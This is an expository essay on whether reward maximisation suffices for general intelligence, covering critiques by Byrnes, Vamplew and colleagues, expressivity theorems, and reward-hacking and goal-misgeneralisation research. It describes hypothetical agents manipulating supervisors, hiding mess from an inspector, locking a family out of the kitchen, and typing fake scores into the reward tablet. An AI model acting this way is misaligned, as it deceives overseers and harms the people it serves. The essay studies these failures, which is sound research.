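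Suppose the circuit scores songs from 0 to 10 and an hour of foraging gives a reward of 4. If the reward for an hour of singing equals the song's score, a beginner whose songs score 1 gets more reward from foraging, so it stops practising when it needs practice most. If the reward is 10 minus the score, the beginner practises, but it gets the most reward by singing as badly as possible. Byrnes also considers rewarding improvement, but a slow learner would then get almost no reward from practice, even though it ought to keep going. A person might want to become a good singer, but most birds probably can't have that thought, and Byrnes sees no feasible way for the genome to specify where that thought is in the brain and mark it as desirable.

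According to Byrnes, evolution solved this with two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls singing gets more reward for a better song, and the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the song is bad.

A commenter on the post replied that evolution had taken a shortcut that AI designers need not take. A bird with a large brain and plenty of time might notice that its first minute of singing brought 1 unit of reward and its second brought 2. It could then try a third minute and work out that practice might eventually bring far more reward than foraging. With the numbers above, a bird that practices for 100 hours at 1 unit an hour gives up 300 units it could have gained by foraging. If its songs then score 9, it gains 5 units an hour over foraging and recovers the loss in 60 hours.

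The commenter later withdrew most of the reply because it relied on a perfect reward signal, which Byrnes had not assumed. I think the reply still works for the narrow question of the bird's practice.

It suggests that the second reward signal helps short-sighted learners, and that a learner could manage without that signal if it looked far enough ahead, just as the pebble collector had to for a quarry to seem worth building.

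Byrnes's next case is harder to answer this way. He imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain learns by one rule: when something bad happens, change every connection so that it is less likely to happen again. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The rule makes him less keen on camping, as intended. But because seeing the spider was part of the bad experience, the rule also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one.

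The commenter thought that reward would eventually teach an agent to change its behaviour rather than its perceptions. Byrnes answered that an agent can't learn from reward that faking its reward is bad, because faking it is rewarded. The protection has to come from how the agent is built. The parts that report on the world must learn from the accuracy of their reports, and the parts that calculate the reward should not learn from that reward.

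AlphaZero is already built like this. Its estimate *v* learns from actual game results, so the program gains nothing by being optimistic about a lost position. Only its choice of moves aims at winning. Byrnes expects the reply that a system with several such components is still reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated. He would accept that, though he did not get the impression that the paper meant it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since reward can be an agent's only goal without being the only signal that trains it.

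Byrnes's main complaint about the paper's biology is that it conflates evolution with the learning a single brain does during its lifetime. He finds the claim trivial if the learner is evolution and the reward is reproductive success, since everyone agrees that evolution produced perception and language. He thinks the claim is mostly false if the learner is a single brain, because brains also use prediction, extra reward signals and circuits that genes fix in advance.

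Byrnes's last case is an AI that tries to invent a better solar panel and also reports to its human supervisors. With one reward for everything, it may choose its words to manipulate the supervisors into helping with the panel. Byrnes would give the part that chooses words its own reward for clear and honest communication. He has no detailed plan for this, and he warns that the parts of such a system might start trying to trick each other.

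Roitblat argues more broadly that reward selects among the available alternatives but cannot create them. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero did not have to learn that it was playing a game or that players take turns, because that structure was built in, and it could not act outside the game, for example by throwing the board on the floor. He doubts that it could learn Monopoly.

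Roitblat is right that AlphaZero's designers supplied the legal moves, but selection can still produce something new when it works on combinations. AlphaZero combined those moves into openings that nobody had given it. A reader of Roitblat's article also objected that neither Skinner nor the DeepMind group assumes a blank slate, since survival and reproduction shaped the learning mechanisms that animals inherit. That objection defends the hypothesis by appealing to evolution, and Byrnes calls this version of the hypothesis trivial.

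Glukhov distinguishes improving something from inventing something. Suppose an agent has to send a message over a noisy line. It can repeat the message *N* times, and trial and error will find the value of *N* that best balances errors against extra transmissions. A block code does much better. It adds a short summary, such as a check sum, to each block of data, which lets the receiver repair some of the errors. Glukhov argues that tuning *N* would never lead to a block code, and that such inventions are human creations. Tuning would indeed never produce a block code if the agent could change only *N*. But an agent that could try any way of encoding the message would get more reward with a block code, and Glukhov gives no proof that it could never find one.

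### Weighted sums and the family dinner

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that reward can drive intelligence, but they object to a scalar reward, which is a single number. They want a vector reward, which has one number for each objective. They agree with the 2021 paper about knowledge, learning and imitation. They disagree about, for example, the more sophisticated uses of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone today and still keep that person's trust.

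"Reward is enough" (2021) argues that a single number can represent a weighted combination of multiple objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can't pick out some of the trade-offs people want. Suppose a kitchen robot has time for one of three plans each evening, and the family gives the result two scores from 0 to 1, one for cleaning and one for dinner. Cleaning has weight *w* and dinner has weight 1 − *w*.

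| Plan | Cleaning, dinner | Weighted sum | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all evening | (1, 0) | *w* | 0 |
| Cook all evening | (0, 1) | 1 − *w* | 0 |
| Do some of each | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The family has to eat every evening and can't cook in filth, so it wants the third plan. No choice of weights will select it. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme plans always beats the third plan's 0.45. A nonlinear utility can select the third plan, for example by making the robot's score for the evening the smaller of its two scores. The extreme plans then get 0 and the third plan gets 0.45.

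The example works only if every evening has to be tolerable. If the family cared only about averages over many evenings, the robot could alternate between cleaning and cooking. Its average would be (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the compromise scores on both tasks, so the family would have no reason to want the compromise.

The example rules out weighted sums, but a single reward could still work, because the smaller of two scores is itself a single number. A designer could give the robot that number as its reward at the end of each evening and get the behaviour the family wants. The reward would only have to depend on the whole evening and not just the robot's latest action.

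Vamplew and colleagues raise a harder case: lexicographic preferences, which rank outcomes by one objective and use a second only to break ties. A family might always prefer the safer option and consider cleanliness only between equally safe ones. If safety and cleanliness both vary continuously, no single number can represent this ranking. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of cleanliness, and the stretches could not overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are fewer fractions than levels of safety.

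In practice, a designer can approximate lexicographic preferences by giving safety a huge weight. If an injury loses the robot 1,000 points, a one-in-a-million risk of injury lowers its expected reward by 0.001 points, and it will accept that risk for any cleaning worth more than that. A family with strictly lexicographic preferences would reject this trade, but it would also refuse to keep knives in the kitchen. Most real families accept tiny risks for ordinary benefits, so the case matters more as mathematics than as a description of what people want.

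Vector rewards have a practical advantage even where a single number would be enough. If the robot receives separate scores for cleaning and dinner, it can learn about both while concentrating on one, and switch quickly when the family's priorities change. If the scores were combined with equal weights, a reward of 0.5 could mean a spotless kitchen and no dinner, or the reverse. The robot might work out which from its other observations, but it would have no signal for how to value each separately. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single reward is a special case of a vector reward, with only one entry, whereas Silver and colleagues had dismissed multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

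Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Like Byrnes, they distinguish evolution, which has the single objective of reproductive fitness, from the animals it produces, which have many objectives. Animals seek food, water, social contact and sex, and avoid pain. Even an appetite for salt involves separate signals from the tongue, the gut and the blood. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days, and they conclude that no single reward signal could combine the two.

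That conclusion is too strong. A single reward could penalise pain heavily at once and penalise hunger more and more as the animal's reserves run down. Separate signals in the body don't rule out a single reward either, because an animal that is both thirsty and frightened still has to choose between drinking and fleeing. If its choices are consistent enough, one number can describe them. The biology does count against the simplicity of the squirrel example, though. A squirrel that maximised only its food would avoid hawks only because being eaten would stop it from eating. The more drives a theorist has to add to the reward, the closer the theory comes to Glukhov's innovator with a calling. The paper argues separately that single rewards are unsafe.

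### The theorems on what rewards can express

Mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely which goals a single number can represent. Most of their negative results concern a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, showed that some tasks can't be expressed with such a reward. Those colleagues included Precup and Singh, who also co-wrote "Reward is enough".

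A small example shows the problem. A robot lays a fork and then a knife, and the family is happy as long as they are on opposite sides of the plate. The reward sees only which item the robot is laying and on which side. Call the payments for the fork $f_L$ and $f_R$, and those for the knife $k_L$ and $k_R$. Then

$$(f_L + k_R) + (f_R + k_L) = (f_L + k_L) + (f_R + k_R)$$

The left side adds the returns of the two acceptable settings, and the right side adds those of the two unacceptable ones. The totals are equal, so the acceptable settings can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are. The problem disappears if the reward for the knife can depend on where the fork went. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel's group later found a simple way to add the missing information to the state.

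Abel and colleagues gave another kind of counterexample, in which the designer cares what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that situation produce exactly the same experience, so they earn the same reward under any reward function. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by defining goals as preferences over what actually happens.

Their main theorem gives exact conditions for the rest. They compare prospects, which are probability distributions over histories, and list five axioms that a goal must satisfy. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical axioms for rational choice under uncertainty.

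| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are ranked or tied | Refusing to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate, and chocolate to apples |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves their ranking unchanged | Travelling as fast as possible within a limit on average risk |
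| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety first at any price |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A shared first step scales the gap between two continuations by a factor that depends only on that step | Laying the knife opposite the fork |

The limit on risk is the least obvious of these. Suppose a taxi's average accident risk may be at most 1%. A slow route has no risk and a fast one has a 2% risk, so the owner prefers the slow route. Now suppose that, whichever route is chosen, there is a 50% chance that the taxi stays parked instead, which has no risk. The fast option's average risk is now 1%, which is allowed, and it gets the taxi further on average, so the owner prefers it. Adding the same alternative to both options has reversed the owner's ranking.

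If a goal satisfies all five axioms, there are a Markov reward *r* and a discount $\gamma$ that express it, and the goal satisfies all five if such a reward and discount exist. The value *u* of a history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h* is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Letting the discount vary from step to step does not account for the fork and knife example. The first step reverses which side is better for the knife, and a discount between 0 and 1 can only shrink a difference, not reverse it.

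Without the fifth axiom, a reward still exists if it may depend on the entire history. It pays the change in value that each step brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These changes add up to the value of the whole run. Bowling and colleagues warn that calculating such a reward can require a memory of everything that has happened, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

This second result is the one relevant to the 2021 paper. Silver and colleagues define the environment as a system whose output can depend on the whole history, and they treat the reward as a special part of that output. Their rewards therefore need not be Markov, so the fork and knife example does not apply to them.

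The same distinction resolves an apparent contradiction about risk. Silver and colleagues write that a single number can represent risk-averse preferences, while Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward generally can't. Suppose an agent should prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists would model this by valuing a total at, say, its square root, which gives about 2.24 for the certain option and 1.66 for the gamble. Taking the square root of each step's reward doesn't work, because two steps of 1 point each would add up to 2, not 1.41, the square root of their total. But a reward that depends on the running total can be 1 for the first point and 0.41 for the second. Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5 and a reward that has to work in any environment. Under those conditions, rescaling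 the return and adding a constant are the only changes that preserve its ranking of histories.

Memory does not help with every goal. Skalse and Abate also show that when objectives are averages over runs, a Markov reward can express only weighted sums of them. It can't express the goal of making the smaller of two averages as large as possible. If the averages are for cleaning and cooking, always cleaning or always cooking scores 0, but tossing a coin at the start of each evening to choose between them scores 0.5. Under any reward, with or without memory, tossing a coin between two policies earns the average of their returns, so it can't beat both. This goal breaks the independence axiom, as the limit on average risk does.

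Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right policy the best one, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and the designer ends up with one of the others. For example, a reward that gives 1 for each action matching the ideal behaviour makes that behaviour optimal, but a robot that did everything right except turn off the stove would still score almost perfectly. Reward can seem to fit every goal because it can make nearly any single behaviour optimal, but it can't reproduce every ranking of the alternatives.

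None of the theorems refutes the reward-is-enough hypothesis, but they do limit the older reward hypothesis, and they matter to anyone writing a reward. Skalse and Abate's last class, modal tasks, is an example. A task is modal if it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does, as in the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An ordinary reward can express this instruction in any one known environment, so it doesn't contradict the 2021 claim. But the designer would have to work out every state from which the agent can still return to the start, and do so again if the environment changed. That might be possible for a robot in one small kitchen, but nobody could do it for the rich environments that Silver and colleagues have in mind.

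## The case that rich environments reward unintended behaviour

Some critics accept that maximising one number could produce general intelligence, and they think this makes the 2021 proposal dangerous. Their main example is the pebble collector, which resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that experiment, an AI enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource because its goal counts only paperclips. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley were struck by the similarity in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post on an AI safety forum. ("Aligned AGI" means artificial general intelligence that acts in line with human interests.) Silver and colleagues present the collector's tools, helpers and corporation as welcome evidence of how much ability a simple reward can produce. But a collector that can quarry and shape pebbles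 could use almost any rock, including the rock under a town, and a reward of +1 per pebble does not count harm to the town.

The group gives a milder example in its academic paper. Software that trades a household's solar power might earn the most by submitting bluff bids, which others in the market would consider unfair. Bluffing is one of the social skills that Silver and colleagues expect a squirrel to learn. The group also complains that Silver and colleagues never suggest a reward suitable for a general intelligence that serves people. Pebbles are an unusually easy case, because a designer can count them and reward each one immediately. The problems people would want a general intelligence to solve rarely offer such simple feedback.

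### What abilities reveal about the reward

Silver and colleagues count it in their favour that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. For a designer who wants to know whether she chose the right reward, this is bad news. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her reward captures what she wants. She trains an agent and finds that it can plan, talk and use tools. By Bayes' rule, the chance that her reward is right is now

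$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{able}) = \frac{0.3\,a}{0.3\,a + 0.7\,b}$$

where *a* is the chance that a right reward would produce such an able agent and *b* is the chance that a wrong one would. If all rewards work equally well, *a* equals *b* and the answer is still 30%. If wrong rewards produced able agents only a third as often, it would rise to 56%.

Mistakes in the reward also do more harm as the agent becomes more capable. A pebble-collecting agent with the wrong reward does little harm if it can only pile up stones on a beach, but it could do a great deal of damage if it can run a corporation.

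### More options for the kitchen robot

The critics' central argument is that a rich environment gives an agent more ways to earn reward through unintended behaviour. Suppose a kitchen robot's reward is the score it gets from an inspector who visits occasionally. In a bare kitchen, the robot can only clean or stand idle, but in a full house it can also reach the cupboards before an inspection, talk to people and lock doors.

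| Option | Where it is available | Inspector's score | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | both | 2 | 2 |
| Clean | both | 7 | 7 |
| Hide the mess before inspections | full house only | 8 | 1 |
| Keep people out of the kitchen | full house only | 9 | −5 |

Cleaning scores only 7 because the family keeps cooking and the inspector always finds some crumbs. Hiding the mess gets the crumbs out of sight but leaves dirty pans in the cupboards. Keeping everyone out of the kitchen keeps it spotless, but the family can no longer use it.

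In the bare kitchen, the score equals the intended value for both options, so a designer who tested the reward there would find nothing wrong with it. The best-scoring option is to clean, which is worth 7 to the family. In the full house, the inspector scores the kitchen in the same way, but the best-scoring option is to keep people out, which is worth −5. The robot's score is 2 higher than in the bare kitchen, and the result is worth 12 less to the family.

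The general result is simple. Let *A* be a set of options, *B* a larger set that contains all of *A*, and *S* the score. Then

$$\max_{x \in B} S(x) \;\geq\; \max_{x \in A} S(x)$$

because the old best option is still available. There is no such guarantee for the intended value of the option with the highest score, which can rise or fall.

Adding options does no harm if none of them outscores the old best, or if the new top scorer is worth at least as much to the family. Suppose the robot in the full house could also teach the children to wash up after themselves, which scores 10 and is worth 10. The robot would choose this over hiding the mess or locking the door, and the family could use its kitchen again. A richer environment can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the highest-scoring option is good or bad.

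A defender can sometimes expect the highest-scoring options to be good. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the amount by which an option's score exceeds the mean is real value. A robot choosing among a million options would therefore serve the family better than one choosing among ten, though the gain in value would be smaller than the gain in score. The critics' case is stronger when errors can be much larger than real differences in value. For example, a spotless kitchen is only slightly better than a clean one, but a robot that could edit the inspector's records might raise its score without limit.

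### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe whatever path training takes. They call a true reward and a proxy "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If $J_1$ is the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ is the expected return under the proxy, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

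$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In the full house, keeping people out and cleaning are such a pair. The bare kitchen has no such pair if the robot must choose one option outright.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans. A proxy that rewards only the attic scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the owner's ranking. Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail in the proxy.

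Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but scores 0 on the proxy. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic is worth 0.5 on average and scores 0.5, so the proxy favours the worse robot.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies alike. The result still holds among only those policies with close to the best proxy score, so a designer can't avoid the problem by assuming that training will weed out poor performers.

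The paper reaches a more hopeful conclusion about finite lists of policies, claiming that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this. The original theorem required only that at least two policies behave differently. But if there are just two policies and one scores higher on the true reward, a proxy can only keep that ranking, reverse it or score them equally, and none of these gives a useful new proxy. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a useful unhackable proxy exists, and the designer may have written a different one.

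A defender would reject the definition, which Skalse and colleagues themselves call "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policy it misranks is an excellent one that it scores too low. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and nobody expects training to find such a policy. They also point out that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

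A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), avoids this objection. It starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the policy with the highest proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. The full-house example also meets this definition. For a reference robot that sometimes cleans and sometimes idles, the proxy and true reward would correlate perfectly, but keeping people out is worse than anything that robot does.

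The strict theorem still matters for simple rewards. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, under their definition, a designer cannot reward a narrow task, such as cleaning, without risking harm to the other things people value, because the narrow reward is a hackable proxy for those broader values. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deploying it.

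### When something is missing from the reward

The theorem shows that a proxy can misrank policies, but it doesn't show how bad the result will be. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete proxy must end badly. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so past a certain point increasing one feature means reducing another.

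Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four features, whose squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
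|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the total value rise together at first, so a designer who checked the results midway would think the proxy was working. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total value falls below its starting level.

In this example, the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a limit it can be arbitrarily large, whatever optimisation method the system uses. Their theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which is plausible if extra amounts of each feature matter less and less. It also requires that at least one of the missing features can fall far enough, and a rich environment makes a difference to this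 second condition. A robot that can shop online and talk to the neighbours could ruin the family's savings and friendships, which a robot that can only move crockery could hardly affect.

A defender would reject the assumption that the designer writes the proxy once and never changes it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drop it themselves later in the paper. If the designer keeps updating the proxy to cover the features she currently cares about most, she can get steady improvement, provided that the robot wastes nothing, doesn't change the world faster than she can react, and doesn't interfere with her updates. Alternatively, if the robot holds every unmentioned feature constant, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange, because the robot would have to leave alone many things that nobody has written down.

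Adding terms to the reward can also produce unintended behaviour. Long tasks often need rewards for progress along the way, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how even a small one can draw the agent away from the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but then leaves the agent in an ordinary state with no reward for 1,000 steps. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points a step. If the designer also gives 5 points a step for being in a state that is useful only for reaching the goal, the agent does best by staying there forever. Similarly, a robot given a small reward for holding a full bucket might keep holding it and never start mopping.

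The example depends on the long wait. If the agent could try again after ten steps, pursuing the goal would earn about 9 points a step and the small reward would do no harm. A defender could reasonably say that many tasks have short waits like this, but a designer has to know whether hers does before she adds the small reward.

### Small errors in what an agent values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study incomplete proxies, which leave some features out altogether. Neth objected in a 2026 review that a proxy might instead cover every feature in a simplified way. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine such proxies and others that are wrong about only a few outcomes. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever harder is certain to push human value towards its lowest possible level.

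Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals, so the agent has to trade one against the other. They show that any efficient compromise, where neither number can rise unless the other falls, is the best outcome for some proxy that gives weight to both. One such outcome is to serve as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction. A defender could reply that the harm depends on which outcomes are possible, and that no proxy of this kind can do serious harm if every efficient compromise is acceptable to people.

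The restaurant example is also relevant to the remedy Vamplew and colleagues propose, a vector reward with separate entries for safety, law and other concerns. Even with every objective listed, someone must still decide how much of one to give up for another. They answer that people can choose among policies the agent has learned for different trade-offs, and change their minds later. After they gave a talk in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

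In another example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The switches allow four outcomes, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. If the agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, it will crash the trains, even though it is wrong about only one outcome.

Suppose that people consider no outcome perfect and that the designers can guarantee only that the agent's values are right for most outcomes. Cross and colleagues prove that, with *N* possible outcomes, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever the allowed error rate is at least 1/*N*. Six switches give 64 outcomes, so an allowed error rate of 1% is safe because even one mistake would exceed it. Seven switches give 128 outcomes, so one mistake is allowed, and that mistake could be about the crash. Each new switch doubles the number of outcomes and so halves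 the error rate the designers can safely allow.

The problem is even worse in a world that varies continuously, because no error rate above zero is low enough to prevent it. The agent's values could always match the correct ones except for a very thin spike at the worst possible state. The agent would then agree with people almost everywhere and still aim for that state.

A defender of the hypothesis would reply that showing such a failure is possible does not show it is likely. Cross and colleagues accept that their spike is "not particularly natural" and that they have not shown how often training would produce such a proxy. If training favours simple functions, as some evidence suggests, an agent that values everything correctly except train crashes may be very improbable. Their results also concern agents with ever greater optimising power, whereas real agents have limits. The kitchen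 robot example does not depend on such a spike, though, because an inspector who comes only occasionally will miss what happens between visits, and a robot can benefit from that in many ordinary ways.

One response is to limit how hard the agent optimises. A quantiliser picks an action at random from, say, the top 10% by score. Suppose a robot has 1,000 plans and the highest-scoring one is a trick. A maximiser always chooses the trick, while this quantiliser chooses it 1% of the time. But the quantiliser also gives up some reward, and "Reward is enough" (2021) derives abilities from getting as much reward as possible.

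### Tampering with the reward

An agent may also be able to interfere with the process that measures or delivers its reward. Skalse and colleagues treat this, called reward tampering, as a special case of reward hacking. A robot tampers if it edits the inspector's records. Hiding dirty pans is deception instead, because the inspector's scoring still works. Covering the inspector's camera is harder to classify. In principle, a designer could write a reward that penalises all tampering, as long as the tampering's effects show up in the information the reward depends on.

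Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives would have a reason to tamper with them. If people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can rule this out.

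Suppose the inspector types each day's score into a tablet, which sends it to the robot. The robot has cleaned the kitchen every day and always received a 7. Its experience is equally consistent with two hypotheses, that a clean kitchen earns reward and that the reward is whatever number the tablet sends. The robot can test the second by typing in a 10 itself.

Say the robot gives the tablet hypothesis a 10% chance, and that a failed test costs it one day's reward. If the test works, it receives 10 a day from then on, and if it fails, it goes back to cleaning for 7. Over 1,000 days, its expected reward from trying is

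$$0.1 \times 10{,}000 + 0.9 \times 999 \times 7 \approx 7{,}294$$

compared with 7,000 from cleaning every day. A robot that cared only about today would expect 1 point from the test and 7 from cleaning, so it would clean. Cohen and colleagues discuss this kind of short-sightedness as one way to avoid the problem, along with imitating people, quantilisation, aversion to risk, and inferring goals from human behaviour. They have concerns about all five. Short-sightedness would certainly be costly for the 2021 argument, since a short-sighted pebble collector would never build a quarry.

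They wrote in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive if people used a capable enough agent of this kind. This conclusion depends on several assumptions. One, according to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat weaker opponents, such as the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all. Another assumption fails if the agent can take only a restricted set of actions.

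Restricting actions is the easiest way to avoid the problem for a system like AlphaZero, which can only move pieces on a board. It is much harder for a defender of rich environments, who needs an agent with many possible actions in a world full of people and machines, including the tablet and the inspector. A defender has a better chance of disputing the assumption about the agent's goal, because an agent that learned from reward might never form hypotheses about where its reward comes from or try to get more of it.

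### Leaving the choice of reward open

Silver and colleagues could accept most of these criticisms and keep their hypothesis, because it is about abilities and leaves the choice of reward open. The formal results don't contradict it either, since they describe agents that already optimise well.

This is a good defence of the hypothesis, but "Reward is enough" also recommends reward maximisation as a way to build general intelligence, and anyone who follows that advice has to choose a reward. A commenter on the post by Vamplew and colleagues found it strange that researchers who think rewards explain everything were "deeply uninterested" in what actual reward signals look like. The same researchers had invited others to work on reducing the amount of experience reinforcement learning needs.

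A designer also can't choose the reward separately from the environment. The inspector's score was a good reward in the bare kitchen. But if the family wants the robot to learn to talk, they have to let it talk to people, including the inspector, and then work out what it could say to get a higher score.

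## The case that reward does not settle what an agent pursues

Both sides have reasoned from the behaviour that earns the most reward. Silver and colleagues argue that this behaviour requires the abilities associated with intelligence, while their critics argue that it includes tampering with the reward. Neither conclusion applies to a real agent unless training produces that behaviour. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that people assume far too readily that it does. In his view, reward is a signal that changes an agent during training, and the agent need not want reward or even represent it.

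Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can't have both. A kitchen robot would qualify if it preferred a filthy kitchen with a perfect score to a clean kitchen with no score. He doubts that training will usually produce such robots.

### What one training update does

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly after seeing how well its actions turned out. In 2023 he added a note limiting it to versions that don't plan with a model of the world. The simplest, called REINFORCE, makes this change after each attempt:

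$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, *a* is the action the agent took, *G* is the return that followed, and *b* is a baseline, usually the average return. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make *a* more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The agent becomes more likely to repeat an action that did better than average and less likely to repeat one that did worse. The return only scales the update, and the policy doesn't have to receive it as an input.

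Suppose the kitchen robot has three options, each with its own parameter, and almost never keeps people out of the kitchen. It happens to clean, and the inspector gives it a 7. The average score is about 4.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the update changes the probabilities as follows:

| Option | Inspector's score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | 2 | 50% | 43.8% |
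| Clean | 7 | 49.9% | 56.1% |
| Keep people out | 9 | 0.1% | 0.099% |

Keeping people out would have scored highest, but it became slightly less likely, because the robot tried something else that worked. Averaged over many attempts, the change in an option's parameter is

$$\alpha\,\pi(a)\,\big(G(a) - \bar{G}\big)$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average return. The first push towards cleaning is therefore about 280 times as strong as the push towards keeping people out. If the robot never tries an option, $\pi(a)$ is zero and so is the push, however high the option would have scored.

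If locking everyone out takes three unusual steps in a row, and the robot tries each 1% of the time, it will do all three once in a million runs on average. Over 10,000 runs, there is about a 1% chance that it does so even once.

Language models learn in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes GRPO, a widely used method in which the model being trained writes a group of answers to each question and training favours the better ones. An answer the model never writes gets no reward. GRPO also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, which also keeps it closer to what it could already do.

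### What the update strengthens

Even when training finds the highest-scoring behaviour, it may leave the agent pursuing something other than the score. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin as the robot does this, so the update strengthens its tendency to spot rubbish and pick it up. The update can't strengthen processing related to the button unless the network is already doing some.

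Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that wording, saying it was not true in general, and replaced it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that this does not favour agents that care about reward over agents that care about something that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects equally.

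This is how goal misgeneralisation arises: an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the reward only during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a famous case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. In a kitchen, suppose that during training every dish on the table was dirty, and the robot earned reward for loading the dishwasher. Three robots with different goals could behave identically until something changed:

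| What the robot pursues | Dirty dishes on the table | Clean plates laid for dinner | Scoring tablet left unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dishes | loads them | leaves them | ignores it |
| A clear table | loads them | removes them | ignores it |
| A high score | loads them | does what it expects to score best | types in a 10 |

The robot that clears away the dinner plates gets no reward for doing so, so it isn't reward hacking. Its reward was fine, but its training never required it to tell a dirty dish from a dish on a table, so a designer who checked only the reward would miss the problem.

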